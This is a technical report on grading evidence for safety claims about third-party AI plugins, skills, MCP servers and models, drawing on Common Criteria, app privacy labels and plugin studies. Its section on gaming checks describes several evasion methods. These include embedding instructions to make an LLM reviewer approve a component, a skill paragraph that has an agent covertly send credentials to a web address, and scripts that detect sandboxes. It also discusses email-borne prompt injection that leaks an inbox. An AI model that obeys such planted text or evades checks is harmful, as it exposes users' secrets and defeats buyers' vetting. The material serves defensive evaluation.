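# Tiers of Evidence for Safety Claims about Third-Party AI Components

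## Third-party AI components, safety claims and the four tiers of evidence

A third-party AI component is a plugin or a model that one party makes and another runs inside its own AI system. That system is usually an agent, which is a language model connected to software that lets it read files, run commands and call online services. An agent repeatedly chooses an action and uses the result to choose the next one. Organisations add components to their agents, as they install ordinary software packages, because somebody else has already done the work. They then have to decide whether the component is safe, and they mostly rely on evidence that somebody else gathered.

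### What the components are and what they can touch

"Plugin" serves here as the general word for any add-on that gives an agent new abilities. The simplest plugin is a skill, a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, which an agent reads and follows. Anthropic's *Agent Skills*, the documentation for skills that work with the company's Claude models, has an example for handling PDF files:

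```
pdf-processing/
    SKILL.md            main instructions
    FORMS.md            guide to filling in forms
    REFERENCE.md        detailed reference
    scripts/
        fill_form.py    utility script
```

The agent loads this folder in stages. At startup it reads only the skill's name and a short description, both from the top of SKILL.md. When a user's request matches the description, the agent reads the rest of SKILL.md, and it opens FORMS.md only if there is a form to fill in. It normally runs fill_form.py without reading the code, so the model receives only the script's output. Even a well-behaved model therefore cannot be relied on to notice that a script is malicious and refuse to run it.

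A skill's network access depends on where it runs. When a developer uses Claude through Anthropic's API (the interface through which other programs call the model), skills run in an isolated container with no network access. In Claude Code, a coding agent that people run on their own computers, the same skill has the same network access as any other program on the machine. A script that tries to upload a file would fail in the API container but could succeed in Claude Code.

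An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent, such as one for querying a database or sending an email, through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to data and software. Some servers run locally, on the user's machine. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that an unrestricted local server has the same privileges as the program that connects to it, which can be enough to copy private keys or wipe files. Other servers run remotely, on the vendor's machines. A remote server receives whatever the agent sends it and returns text for the agent to read, and the buyer never holds its code. Its list of tools can change during use, and the protocol has a standard message for announcing such changes. Under the protocol's official specification, developers should treat tools as arbitrary code execution and distrust tools' descriptions of themselves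 unless they come from a trusted server.

Vendors often ship several of these components together. According to Anthropic, a Claude Code plugin can add skills, agents, MCP servers and hooks (commands that run automatically at set moments, such as the start of every session). Red Hat, the enterprise software company, points out in its August 2026 guide to securing these plugins that every part of a plugin inherits the user's full permissions and that hooks and scripts run with no model in between. The parts also call one another. A skill may invoke a command, which calls a script, which contacts a remote server, even though the user agreed only to the installation and not to each of these steps.

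Model weights are the numbers that a model learned in training, and anyone can download them for millions of models from public hubs. Loading them can run code in two ways. First, many weight files use Python's pickle format. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains that a pickle is a stack of instructions that Python carries out when it opens the file, and these can execute any code the file's author put there. Second, some models come with code alongside the weights. In *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) describe how models with unusual designs ship with their own Python files, which run with full system privileges once the user switches on an option named trust_remote_code. They analysed around 45,000 repositories containing such code across five model-sharing platforms.

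Safer file formats deal with the pickle problem, and a cautious user can refuse models that need custom code, but neither step addresses how the model itself behaves. The downloaded weights determine what an agent running on them writes and which actions it chooses, and nobody can yet reliably detect a hidden behaviour by inspecting the weights the way a reviewer inspects code.

The last kind of component is a model reached through a vendor's interface. The organisation sends text to the vendor's servers and gets text back. None of the vendor's code has to run on the organisation's machines, so the loading problem does not arise. But the vendor receives everything the agent sends, including any documents the agent has picked up, and if this model drives the agent, its replies determine which commands run. The organisation cannot inspect the weights and can only study the model's answers to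 its questions. It often cannot independently confirm that the vendor is still serving the same model under the same name.

### Safety claims and the evidence for them

A safety claim is a statement that a named version of a component, used in a stated way, will not cause a stated harm. For example, a claim about the PDF skill might be that version 1.0 of pdf-processing, in a container without network access, will not send the contents of a user's documents to anyone outside the company. Without the version and the container, the claim would also cover files that nobody has looked at and use in Claude Code, where the facts are different. The claim covers only the stated harm, so it would still be true if the skill deleted every document it touched.

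Evidence for a claim is anything more likely to be observed if the claim is true than if it is false. The four tiers grade evidence by how someone checked the claim.

Self-attestation is the vendor's own statement that its component meets a requirement, and the person relying on it sees only what the vendor chose to write. Agent Skills' *Specification*, for example, includes an optional header field for stating what a skill needs, such as network access. The validation tool that comes with the format checks that the header is well formed and follows the naming rules, but does not check that it is accurate.

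Static analysis means examining a component's files without running them. It covers the files in the package, including scripts that would rarely run, but not what a script will download later. Hugging Face's scanner for weight files, for example, lists the outside functions that a pickle file refers to and highlights any that look suspicious. The company warns users that the method is "not 100% foolproof".

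Sandbox testing means running a component in an isolated environment and recording what it does. The checker sees actual behaviour, but only in the runs that took place. In *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues had an agent use skills in a sandbox while they logged its commands, system calls, network traffic and file changes. They caution that a run with no malicious action is not enough to conclude that a skill is benign.

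In an independent audit, a party outside the vendor gathers its own evidence and signs an opinion. The auditor sees only what the agreement with the vendor allows. That might include source code, internal records and interviews with staff, or it might be less than a free scanner checks. For example, an auditor who spends three weeks on a company's password rules and hiring checks may never open the plugin that the company sells. Audits therefore need their own grades, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) sets out a scale of "AI Assurance Levels" for audits of the leading AI companies.

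Store review is a mixture of the four tiers rather than a fifth, and is run by the platform that distributes the components. The mixture varies a good deal between platforms, so "it passed store review" can describe components that went through different checks. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) compares three marketplaces for skills. ClawHub hosts the skills itself, reviews uploads and scans them with an antivirus service and a language model. Skills.sh lists skills that stay in their authors' repositories on GitHub, the code-hosting site, and shows results from several outside scanners. SkillsDirectory also points to outside repositories, but it moderates submissions and applies more than 50 automated detection rules.

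Even the facts about a single marketplace can be hard to establish. Red Hat describes the Claude Code marketplace as having no centralised vetting. Rubinlake's *Claude Code Plugin Marketplace Trial* reports that Anthropic's documentation describes automated safety screening, with each plugin tied to one version of its code. The two accounts may concern different marketplaces, since Claude Code can install plugins from Anthropic's own marketplace or from anyone else's. A buyer would have to find out which tiers their marketplace applied, and to which version of the plugin.

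Three older schemes have dealt with the same problem. Common Criteria is an international standard under which a licensed laboratory evaluates a security product, such as a smart card or firewall, against a written statement of what it is supposed to do. A SOC 2 report gives an accounting firm's opinion on a service company's controls over security and related matters. App store review is the check that companies such as Apple and Google make before offering an app to phone users.

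### Five ways to pass without being safe

Gaming is anything a supplier does that makes an unsafe component more likely to pass a check without making it safer. There are five ways to do this.

The supplier can narrow the scope of the check so that it covers less than the buyer will run. For example, a supplier might submit a skill's folder for examination but leave out the remote server that the skill calls.

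A supplier can influence the checker. An auditor who hopes for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient, and a supplier with a choice of laboratories can pick the most lenient one. If the checker is a language model, the supplier can try a cruder method and add instructions to the component for the model to approve it.

It can disguise the component, so that the harmful part is still within the scope of the check but looks harmless. Red Hat gives two versions of one skill text. The first tells the agent to open a project's settings file and report any missing entries. The second adds a paragraph telling the agent to read the user's cloud and GitHub credentials "for accurate environment detection", send them to a web address, and not trouble the user with the details. The added paragraph has the same helpful tone as the rest, and a tired reader could easily miss it in a 200-line skill.

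A component can also detect a test and behave well until it ends. For example, a script might check for signs of a sandbox, such as an empty home folder or obviously fake passwords, and do nothing suspicious if it finds them.

Finally, the component can change after approval. A remote server can start returning different text even if the files a reviewer read stay the same. Installed plugins can change too. By default, Claude Code automatically updates plugins from most of Anthropic's official marketplaces, but not those from third-party ones. Someone other than the original author can also make the change. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills listed on two marketplaces whose GitHub addresses a stranger could have taken over without having to fool a scanner, because the listings still pointed to account names that were free to register again. One of the skills had 2,032 downloads.

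Honest vendors also do some of these things, such as limiting an audit's scope to save money or pushing updates to fix bugs. A vendor's use of one of the five routes is therefore weak evidence of bad intent. Whatever the intent, the check loses value because the buyer is no longer running quite the same component that the checker examined.

### How much a pass is worth

One number captures what gaming does to a check. The likelihood ratio of a pass is the chance that a safe component passes divided by the chance that an unsafe one does:

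likelihood ratio of a pass = P(pass, if safe) ÷ P(pass, if unsafe)

Suppose 90% of safe components pass a check and 10% of unsafe ones do. The ratio of these pass rates is 9. Multiplying the odds that a component is safe before the check by this ratio gives the odds after it passes. If 900 of 1,000 components are safe, the odds of safety start at 9 to 1. Of these components, 810 safe ones and 10 unsafe ones pass, so the odds that a passing component is safe are 81 to 1.

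Now suppose the makers of the unsafe components learn how the check works, and 90% of their products pass. The ratio falls to 90 ÷ 90, or 1. The check passes 810 safe components and 90 unsafe ones, which is 9 to 1, the same proportion as before the check. The buyer sees no difference, because the checker does the same work and issues the same certificate, and safe components pass as often as before.

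The ratio is more sensitive to the percentage of unsafe components that pass than to the percentage of safe ones. If the check passed only 60% of safe components instead of 90%, the ratio would fall by a third, from 9 to 6. If it passed 20% of unsafe components instead of 10%, the ratio would fall by half, from 9 to 4.5. False positives, meaning harmless components that a check flags as dangerous, waste a buyer's time and rule out useful tools, but they weaken a pass as evidence of safety much less than unsafe components that get through.

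The second percentage is also harder to measure. A researcher can estimate it only from components already known to be unsafe, and those tend to come from attackers who had no particular reason to beat the check under study. A supplier who has studied the check will probably beat it more often than those attackers did, so it makes sense to read a measured ratio as the value of a pass when suppliers are not trying very hard to beat the check.

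This is why a higher tier, which usually costs more and lets the checker see more, is better evidence only if its ratio holds up when suppliers try to game the check. A file scan with a ratio of 3 that suppliers cannot shift is better evidence than an elaborate sandbox test whose ratio falls from 9 to 1 once components learn to detect the sandbox. Some ways of gaming the checks bypass every tier. A supplier who swaps the component after approval defeats an audit as easily as a scan. A more thorough audit does not help, but keeping the version fixed does, at least for components that the buyer can hold a copy of.

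### The size of the task

Holzbauer and colleagues collected 238,180 distinct skills from the three marketplaces and from GitHub in early 2026. If a careful reader needed an hour for each, reading them all once would take about 119 working years. Some skills would move or disappear in that time. The marketplaces' indexes already pointed to 21,800 skills that were no longer in their listed repositories. Most of the material is prose. Only 12% to 16% of the skills from Skills.sh, SkillsDirectory and GitHub contained a script, compared with 44% on ClawHub. Automated scanners can process this volume, but their results differ widely, and the share of skills reported as malicious ranged from 6% on one marketplace to 46.8% on another.

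The supply of models is larger still. Siddiq and colleagues put it at about 2.1 million on Hugging Face alone in January 2026, with thousands more added every day, and they consider manual review impractical at that rate. Full audits will cover only a tiny fraction of these components. For nearly all the rest, buyers who want more evidence than the vendor's claims and scan results will have to produce it in-house.

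## How Common Criteria separates the claim from the strength of the check

A buyer who has to gather evidence in-house must first decide what the evidence should show. "Is this plugin secure?" is too vague to test. Under Common Criteria, the vendor writes down its claims before a laboratory checks anything, and the thoroughness of the check gets a separate grade. The claims and the grade are easy to confuse, especially when a vendor advertises only the grade.

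### Writing down the claim

Part 1 of Common Criteria (2022) calls the thing under examination the target of evaluation. It may be a whole product, or part of one, or several products together. The evaluation covers only what is inside the target's boundary, and vendors are not supposed to present an evaluation of one part as an evaluation of the whole product.

The vendor states its claim in a document called the security target, which identifies the product, the assets that need protection, the threats to those assets and the functions meant to counter those threats. A threat consists of a threat agent, an adverse action and an asset. One of the standard's examples is a skilled, paid hacker who remotely copies confidential files from a company's network. The standard also counts accidents and users who make honest mistakes as threat agents.

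The security target also lists assumptions about the product's environment, such as that its users are trained or that it never connects to an untrusted network. Evaluators may object to an assumption that is unrealistic for the type of product, but otherwise they treat the assumptions as true without testing them. If a vendor cannot get evidence about a third-party part, that part is also treated as environment and assumed to work as intended. For an agent plugin that relies on another company's server, this rule could exclude the riskiest part from the check.

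A protection profile is a reusable set of requirements for a type of product, such as firewalls. Customers, governments or industry groups can write one, and vendors then write security targets that conform to it. Two firewalls that conform to the same profile have met the same basic requirements, so a buyer can compare them. Without a profile, each vendor picks its own requirements.

According to *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019), the vendor produces the evidence, including the security target, and a private laboratory evaluates the product. A national certifying body oversees the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023), a large study of certified products, reports that certification takes months or even years and can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more.

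### Seven levels of checking

Part 5 of Common Criteria (2022) defines seven Evaluation Assurance Levels, or EALs. ISO (2026), the international standards body, published a new edition of this part in April 2026. In the 2022 edition, each level adds evidence to the one below it:

| Level | Main evidence added | Attacker the product should resist |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1, functionally tested | The laboratory reads the user guidance and interface description, searches for publicly known vulnerabilities and runs its own tests | Not stated |
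| EAL2, structurally tested | The vendor supplies a basic design and its own test results, and the laboratory repeats a sample of the tests and analyses the design for vulnerabilities | Basic |
| EAL3, methodically tested and checked | The vendor's tests cover more of the security functions, and the vendor shows how it protects the product from tampering during development | Basic |
| EAL4, methodically designed, tested and reviewed | The vendor supplies a more detailed design and the source code of the security functions, and the laboratory examines part of the code | Enhanced-basic |
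| EAL5, semi-formally designed and tested | The vendor describes the design in a more rigorous notation and gives the software a clearer structure | Moderate |
| EAL6, semi-formally verified design and tested | The vendor supplies a mathematical model of selected security policies and a simple, layered design | High |
| EAL7, formally verified design and tested | The vendor adds a formal specification and high-level design, and the laboratory repeats all of the vendor's tests | High |

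The last column refers to the effort an attack would take, which depends on factors such as the attacker's expertise, resources and motivation. A plus sign, as in EAL4+, means the vendor has added requirements from outside the level's standard package.

The standard describes EAL4 as the highest level that vendors are likely to find affordable for an existing product line. Vendors who want EAL5 will probably have to design the product for it. EAL7 is practical only for products with a narrow set of security functions that suit extensive mathematical analysis, and few agent plugins would come close to that level.

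An evaluation assurance level (EAL) indicates how thoroughly a product was checked, not how secure it is. Jonathan Shapiro gives a deliberately silly example in *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*. A customer needs software that paints the screen black, and a vendor sells EAL4-certified software that very reliably paints it red. The certificate is genuine, but the software is useless to this customer.

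The same problem affects the likelihood ratio of a pass. Suppose a firewall's security target covers attacks from the internet but not from an employee's laptop. An EAL5 evaluation should catch more firewalls that fail against internet attacks than an EAL2 evaluation, so a pass at EAL5 has a higher ratio for that claim. But firewalls that are unsafe against attacks from the laptop could pass about as often as safe ones, because the evaluation doesn't check for those attacks, so the ratio for the laptop claim would stay close to 1 at any level.

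### Windows 2000 at level 4

In October 2002, Microsoft announced that Windows 2000 had earned an EAL4 certificate after a "multiyear, multimillion-dollar commitment" (Microsoft, 2002). Richard Clarke, who chaired the US President's Critical Infrastructure Protection Board, called it "a great step forward".

The claim behind the certificate was modest. Microsoft had used the US National Security Agency's *Controlled Access Protection Profile* (1999), which was meant for a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" that needed protection from accidental or casual attempts to break in. The profile was not meant for use against determined, well-funded attackers, and it did not fully address malicious developers or administrators. It also assumed that the same management ran every other system the product communicated with, which rules out ordinary use of the internet.

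The US certifying body is the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP). Its *Validation Report Microsoft Corporation Windows 2000* (2002) repeats the main assumptions and describes the expected setting as "a relatively benign environment" where users might still try to bypass the controls. The certificate covered three editions of Windows 2000, each with Service Pack 3 and one specific hotfix.

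Shapiro, then at Johns Hopkins University, restated the profile as advice to keep the computer off the internet, not use email, and install software only from developers you trust completely. Shapiro acknowledged that no more complete profile for operating systems was available at the time, and that commercial Unix-type systems such as Linux were no better in this respect. The profile required only EAL3, so Microsoft had paid for more checking than it needed, but the extra checking did not change the assumption that users were friendly.

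One reader pointed out that the profile was written for a "moderate" level of risk. In a mailing-list reply, *Windows 2000 declared secure* (2002), Shapiro attributed the word to "grade inflation" among Common Criteria specialists, who feared that assurance would look impossibly difficult.

The certificate also had defenders. A blog post, *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* (2004), complains that people often overstate what an EAL shows about a product's security. RCPmag's *Windows and Common Criteria* (2003) dismisses many of the attacks on the certification as "the usual slams" against Microsoft, but calls some of the opinions refreshing.

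Shapiro also overstated the case by writing that an EAL4 evaluation does not have to examine the software at all. According to NIAP, the laboratory installed Windows 2000 in five configurations and ran Microsoft's entire automated test suite on each. It then wrote its own tests, partly for areas it thought Microsoft had missed or covered badly. Microsoft also met an additional requirement for a systematic way of fixing flaws. The evaluation therefore produced a fair amount of evidence, but for a narrow claim.

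Shapiro could make this criticism because the claim was public, so he could read the profile and see which attackers it left out. A buyer who sees only a "verified" badge next to a plugin cannot tell what the claim leaves out.

### Why the United States moved to profiles

NIAP later stopped using the levels. Forum Systems' *EAL Certification is Dead* dates the change to October 2009 and blames vendors. It says they could set the boundary of the evaluation themselves, so they typically set it narrowly to finish faster, then advertised a high level without mentioning how little it covered. Corsec's *NIAP's Targeted Assurance Protection Profiles* gives a more practical reason, that higher-level evaluations take longer and cost more because the laboratory has to review more evidence. Black Box's *niap certification vs eal certification for security testing* dates the end of level-based evaluations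 to 2013 and says the aim was "achievable, repeatable, testable" results. All three companies have a commercial interest in the subject. NIST's *Evaluation Assurance Level*, a US government glossary entry, confirms the change but does not explain it.

Under the new approach, a profile contains both the requirements and the checks for one type of product. The current standard has a strict version of this called exact conformance, in which a vendor's security target can use only requirements from the profile. A vendor can no longer leave out a mandatory function or add one that has no agreed test.

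This makes the old numbers even less useful for comparing products. sec-certs' *Common Criteria*, an online database of certificates, lists a Juniper network switch with a US certificate at EAL1 and a French identity-card application at EAL4+, both certified on 1 June 2026. The application's higher level does not mean it is more secure than the switch, because the products do different jobs and face different threats. The US certificate is valid for two years and the French one for five.

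Fixed requirements have a drawback. In atsec's *Programming the Evaluation Robot* (2012), a post on an evaluation laboratory's blog, an evaluator with 30 years in the field argues that an evaluation reduced to a checklist "has no value at all". That seems too strong for accidental flaws, since a checklist can catch a missing security function. The objection is more serious if the supplier is hostile. A published list stops suppliers from choosing their own scope, but it also lets them see exactly which tests to prepare for. Someone checking plugins could partly avoid this by publishing the claim and keeping some of the tests private.

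### What the European scheme requires

The European Union still uses the depth of checking as its main grade. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) sets out its scheme, the EUCC, which covers information technology products and their documentation and also certifies protection profiles.

Certificates come in two levels, "substantial" and "high". Article 4 of the regulation bases the level on the vulnerability analysis, a part of the evaluation that has five grades. Grades 1 and 2 count as substantial, and grades 3 to 5 count as high. EAL4 requires grade 3, the lowest grade that counts as high. This is a sensible measure because vulnerability analysis is where the laboratory tries to break the product instead of reviewing how the vendor built it. The regulation also provides for peer assessment of certification bodies, which should make it harder for a vendor to benefit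 from an unusually lenient one.

A 2025 European Commission amendment covers the reassessment of certified products that have not changed but face changed threats. If the reassessment succeeds, the certification body confirms the certificate or issues a new one with a later expiry date. If it fails, the body withdraws the certificate and may issue another with a different scope.

Product updates cause the opposite problem. In July 2026 the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Common Criteria* page carried a notice about a critical vulnerability in a certified version of Cisco's router software. It advised users to move to a newer version. The advice was sound, but a customer who followed it would no longer be running the version that the notice listed as certified.

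### Whether higher levels meant fewer flaws

Researchers have found serious flaws in products with high-level certificates, including chips designed mainly to protect secret keys. ROCA, disclosed in 2017, was a weakness in how Infineon chips generated keys for RSA, a widely used encryption and signature method. An attacker could work out some secret keys from the matching public keys, without touching the chip. TPM-Fail, published in 2019, exploited small differences in how long certain chips, including a certified one from STMicroelectronics, took to produce a signature.

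EUCLEAK, which Thomas Roche of the French security company NinjaLab published in 2024, used electromagnetic signals from Infineon chips to recover secret keys. Roche reported that the flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years, through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest levels. The chips can be defended on the grounds that EUCLEAK required physical access to the device and specialised equipment, and that no evaluation level promises resistance to every possible attacker, but this defence does not work for ROCA.

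ROCA also showed how hard it can be to trace a flaw in one component through the products built on it. According to Janovsky and colleagues, EU member states received an incident memo in June 2017 that named two affected products and their supplier, but not the maker of the vulnerable chip inside them. Estonia, whose national identity cards used vulnerable chips, did not receive the information it needed until early September, shortly before local elections with online voting. The two products' certificates referred to the certificates of their chips, so someone with a searchable database could have traced the products to those chips. An organisation with many agent plugins has the same problem if several of them share a script or server.

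Janovsky and colleagues tried to find out whether higher levels help on average, which individual cases cannot show. They collected 1,631 active and 3,725 archived certificates and matched the products to a US government database of known vulnerabilities. They found at least one vulnerability for 362 products, which is probably an undercount. About 59% of the vulnerabilities became public after the product's certification.

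They then measured whether products with higher levels had fewer vulnerabilities, using a correlation that runs from -1 to 1. The correlation was -0.02 for the number of vulnerabilities, which is practically nothing. It was -0.28 for their average severity, so products with higher levels tended to have less severe vulnerabilities. The grade of vulnerability analysis, the measure the EUCC uses, correlated slightly more strongly with severity, at -0.34.

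This gives some support to defenders of certification, but it does not prove that the evaluations made the products safer. Products at higher levels may be simpler, or their vendors may be more careful to begin with. The analysis also left out smart cards, because that industry rarely reports flaws to the database. Smart cards and similar chips account for many of the higher-level certificates, so the figures provide little evidence about the products that go through some of the most demanding checks.

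The same researchers read 25 update documents for certified products in which vulnerabilities had appeared. One update fixed three flaws that were already public when the product was first certified three years earlier. In another, the vendor kept a vulnerable feature and changed the guidance to make sure it stayed switched off. Several vendors argued that a flaw was outside the scope of the evaluation and gave their reasons in a non-public document. A narrow scope can therefore help a vendor pass the evaluation and later argue that a flaw falls outside it.

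### Restating "our email plugin is secure"

A buyer can borrow the method without paying for a Common Criteria evaluation. Take an imaginary email plugin, version 2.4.1, whose vendor says it is secure. It consists of a skill with some scripts and a remote MCP server that the vendor runs. The buyer can start with the threats that matter and turn the vendor's sentence into four claims:

| Claim | Version and permissions | Attacker | Harm that will not happen | Period |
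|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Version 2.4.1; can read mail and save drafts, but not send | Anyone who can email the user | Text in an incoming message causes the agent to pass other messages to an outsider | 90 days, or until the plugin or the agent's model changes |
| 2 | The local files of version 2.4.1; can read mail and contact the vendor's server | The vendor, or someone who has tampered with its code | The scripts send mail or passwords to any other address | As long as the installed files match the ones checked |
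| 3 | The remote server used by version 2.4.1; receives messages from the agent | The vendor's staff, or an intruder on the server | Someone reads a message more than 24 hours after it arrived | 1 January to 30 June 2027 |
| 4 | Version 2.4.1; can read and delete mail | None; the user or the agent makes a mistake | The plugin permanently deletes a message without asking the user | 90 days, or until the plugin or the agent's model changes |

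The table makes gaps easier to see. If the vendor's only evidence is a scan of the plugin's files, the vendor has some support for claim 2 and almost none for claim 3. None of the claims covers an agent allowed to send email, so a buyer who wants that would need a fifth claim. Buyers can check a SOC 2 report or an AI agent certificate in the same way, since either may leave out the part of the service they care about.

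The periods differ because the buyer can prevent changes to the plugin's files but not to the server. Evidence about the server from one day in January only weakly supports a claim about June.

The buyer should also write down each claim's assumptions. Claim 1 assumes that the agent has no other way to send data out. If the agent also has a web browser, a malicious email might cause it to open a web address that contains text from the user's inbox, even if the plugin has no permission to send anything. The vendor cannot check this assumption, because only the buyer knows which other tools the agent has.

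Common Criteria is less suited to handling the agent's model. If the plugin is the target of evaluation, the model is part of the environment, and an evaluator could assume that it behaves properly. But claim 1 depends heavily on whether the model follows instructions in a stranger's email. The plugin might be safe with one model and unsafe with another, so the claim should name the model, and whoever checks it should test the plugin with that model.

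### Applying the method to a model

The same approach works up to a point when the component is a model. Suppose a company uses one to summarise customer support tickets, and the vendor says the model is safe. A more useful claim would be that a particular copy of the weights, with access to customer records but no ability to send messages, will not put one customer's personal data into the summary of another customer's ticket. The claim would assume that the attacker is a customer who can write anything in a ticket, and it would last for 90 days or until the company changes the weights or the model's instructions.

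That claim is testable, because a checker can usually tell whether a summary contains someone else's address. Other harms are much harder to specify. A vendor may claim that its model will not give dangerous medical advice, but two doctors may disagree about which answers count as dangerous, and nobody can list in advance all the questions that patients might ask.

From EAL4 upwards, an evaluator can compare the requirements with the design and the source code, but cannot do the same with a model's weights. The vendor might instead claim a failure rate, such as no more than one leak in 1,000 attempts with a specified set of test tickets. This claim is precise, but it doesn't cover other tickets that an attacker could write.

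A buyer can often get a firmer claim by restricting what the model can access. If the summariser can open only the records of the customer who wrote the ticket, a malicious ticket cannot make it fetch another customer's.

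## Weighing what the vendor says about itself

One claim about the imaginary email plugin was that nobody reads a message on the vendor's server more than 24 hours after it arrived. The buyer cannot inspect that server, so the evidence will probably be the vendor's own statement. Self-attestation is the lowest tier of evidence, but for some claims it is the only one available. Its value depends on whether the buyer could find out that the statement was false, and on what would then happen to the vendor.

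### What a buyer can check

Vendors make statements about themselves in several forms:

| Form | What it contains | What the buyer can check | What the buyer has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security questionnaire | The vendor's answers to a buyer's questions, such as whether staff use two-factor login | Whether the answers are complete and agree with the vendor's public documents | Most of the vendor's internal practices |
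| Declared permissions | A list of what a plugin needs or does, such as network access | Whether local code matches the list | What a remote server does with the data it receives |
| Model card | A document on a model's intended uses, training data, test results and known weaknesses | Test results, if the buyer can run the same test on the same model | The training data, and any bad results the vendor left out |
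| Privacy label | A standard summary in an app store of the data an app collects, and why | Which data leaves the phone | What the company does with the data afterwards |
| Signed compliance statement | An officer's signature under a list of security practices | Who signed, when and for which product | Whether the company follows the practices |

The test results are the easiest part of a model card to check, especially if the buyer can download the weights. But a buyer who reproduces a good score may still learn little from it, because the test questions may have been in the training data and the vendor chose which tests to report.

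Declared permissions are often missing. An MCP server can attach annotations to its tools, in which the vendor states, for example, that a tool only reads data or that it may destroy data. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) collected the annotations of 98,291 tools in July 2026 and found none on 26% of them. One publisher accounted for 45% of the tools and had filled in every field for each. Without that publisher, the share with no annotations was 47.2%. The study did not run any of the tools, so it could not determine how many annotations were true.

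*When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) points out that an annotation protects a user only if it causes the application to ask for confirmation. This gives vendors a reason to understate a tool's danger, since a tool marked as read-only may interrupt the user less often.

### How often privacy labels are wrong

Phone apps provide some of the best evidence on how far vendors' statements about their products differ from what the products do. Apple introduced privacy labels in December 2020, and Google followed in 2022. Developers fill in the labels themselves, and Apple states that it has not verified them.

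*Lalaine* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2022) ran iPhone apps and compared the data they sent over the internet with their privacy labels. Of the 5,102 apps tested fully, 3,423 (67%) had labels that did not comply with Apple's rules, and 3,281 of these sent some data that the label left out altogether. The study concentrated on apps that used sensitive data or whose labels disagreed with their privacy policies, so the 67% is not an estimate for the whole store.

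The results for Android look no better. In *Abandon All Hope Ye Who Enter Here*, Arkalakis, Diamantaris and colleagues (2024) ran nearly 5,000 apps over time. They found that 81% misrepresented their data practices, according to *PrivPRISM* (2026), a later paper on Google's labels.

Other researchers compare a vendor's statements with each other, which is easier but shows less. Khatun, Bello and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure Divergence*, used a language model to compare the labels of 6,051 Android apps with the same apps' privacy policies. About a third of the individual disclosures disagreed, and over 90% of apps had at least one mismatch. The second figure is less alarming than it sounds, because each app involves 28 comparisons (14 types of data, each either collected or shared). If the model got 5% of them wrong at random, about 76% of consistent apps would seem to have a mismatch.

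### Mismatches in agent plugins

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, used a language model to compare tools' descriptions with their code. They found at least one mismatch in 775 of 2,214 servers, or 35%. They checked 200 of the flagged tools by hand and judged that the model was wrong about eight. One trading tool was described as asking for the user's approval before placing an order, but its code placed the order directly. Another tool, described as converting "local" PDF files, uploaded them to an outside service.

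Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, did a similar comparison for skills. Its summary, *Trust No Skill*, attributes 81.1% of the classified mismatches to developer oversight and 18.9% to adversarial intent. These are not percentages of skills, and they depend heavily on how the researchers counted.

*Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* (Wu, Li and Liu, 2026) examines 49,943 skills from the OpenClaw registry, using a list of 29 capabilities such as reading credentials or sending web requests. For each skill, software compared the capabilities that the skill's author had declared with those it found in the code and instructions, without running anything. A difference in either direction counted as a deviation, such as reading a password without declaring it or declaring network access and never using it. The software found 250,706 deviations,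 and 80% of skills had at least one.

The researchers then grouped similar deviations and set aside those that fitted no group. That left 163,754 deviations with intent labels. Fixed rules supplied 45.9% of the labels (the figure in the summary is roughly two-thirds) and a language model supplied the rest. The 81.1% includes 8,004 deviations that the classifier labelled ambiguous. Two people checked a sample of 150 deviations, but only for whether the evidence showed the capability in question, and nobody validated the intent labels.

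The 18.9% could therefore be too high or too low. It could be too high because one rule labels a deviation as credential theft if the skill handles credentials and also sends data out, but the software does not record where the data goes. A weather skill that sends its own access key to its own weather service might be labelled as credential theft. The figure could be too low because about 40% of the grouped deviations were capabilities that skill developers had declared but not used, which are almost always harmless. If nearly all the adversarial labels fall on undeclared behaviour, they make up about 31% of it.

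Wu and colleagues also judged 8.8% of the skills in the paper to be malicious, although they describe these as candidates for review rather than confirmed attacks. This figure is probably more useful to a buyer choosing a skill.

### Honest mistakes and lies

Many developers who make false statements probably believe them. Xiao and colleagues looked at 18 guides in which suppliers of ready-made app code tell developers what to put on their privacy labels. Fourteen of the guides were wrong, incomplete or vague. Flurry's analytics code, for example, collected precise locations from 76 apps, but in its guide the company did not tell developers to declare this. A plugin author who includes someone else's library could easily make the same mistake.

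Clearer specifications would help these developers. A registry could give them a fixed list of capabilities with definitions and examples, and a tool that drafts their declaration from the code. This would do little to stop developers from lying. Wu and colleagues describe a skill for editing presentations whose author declared only file access. Every 30 seconds, one line in a long script opened a connection that let someone else control the computer. A better form would not have made the author admit this, so someone independent had to inspect the code.

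Still, reducing honest mistakes makes lies easier to find. Suppose every unsafe skill has a mismatch, but so do 80% of safe ones. Finding a mismatch then multiplies the odds that a skill is unsafe by only 1.25. If clearer forms cut that 80% to 10%, a mismatch would multiply the odds by 10.

### What gives a statement weight

A vendor's statement is worth more if it is specific enough to prove false. A single counterexample would refute "Version 2.4.1 writes only to the folder that the user selects", whereas "This plugin handles files responsibly" hardly commits the vendor to anything. Safety rules in skills tend to be closer to the second kind. *No Attack Required* (2026) notes that they are written in ordinary language, which different agents, or different runs of one agent, may interpret differently.

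A vendor can also avoid making a false statement by declaring too much. *Do Android App Developers Accurately Report Collection of Privacy-Related Data?* (2024) gives the example of Instagram, whose label listed every type of data. Such a list leaves out nothing, but it does not help users much.

A vendor's statement is also more credible if a named person signs it and there is a penalty for a false one. The signatory then has a reason to ask colleagues whether it is true. Without some such deterrent, a vendor with an unsafe product will give the same answers as other vendors, and the likelihood ratio of a pass will be close to 1.

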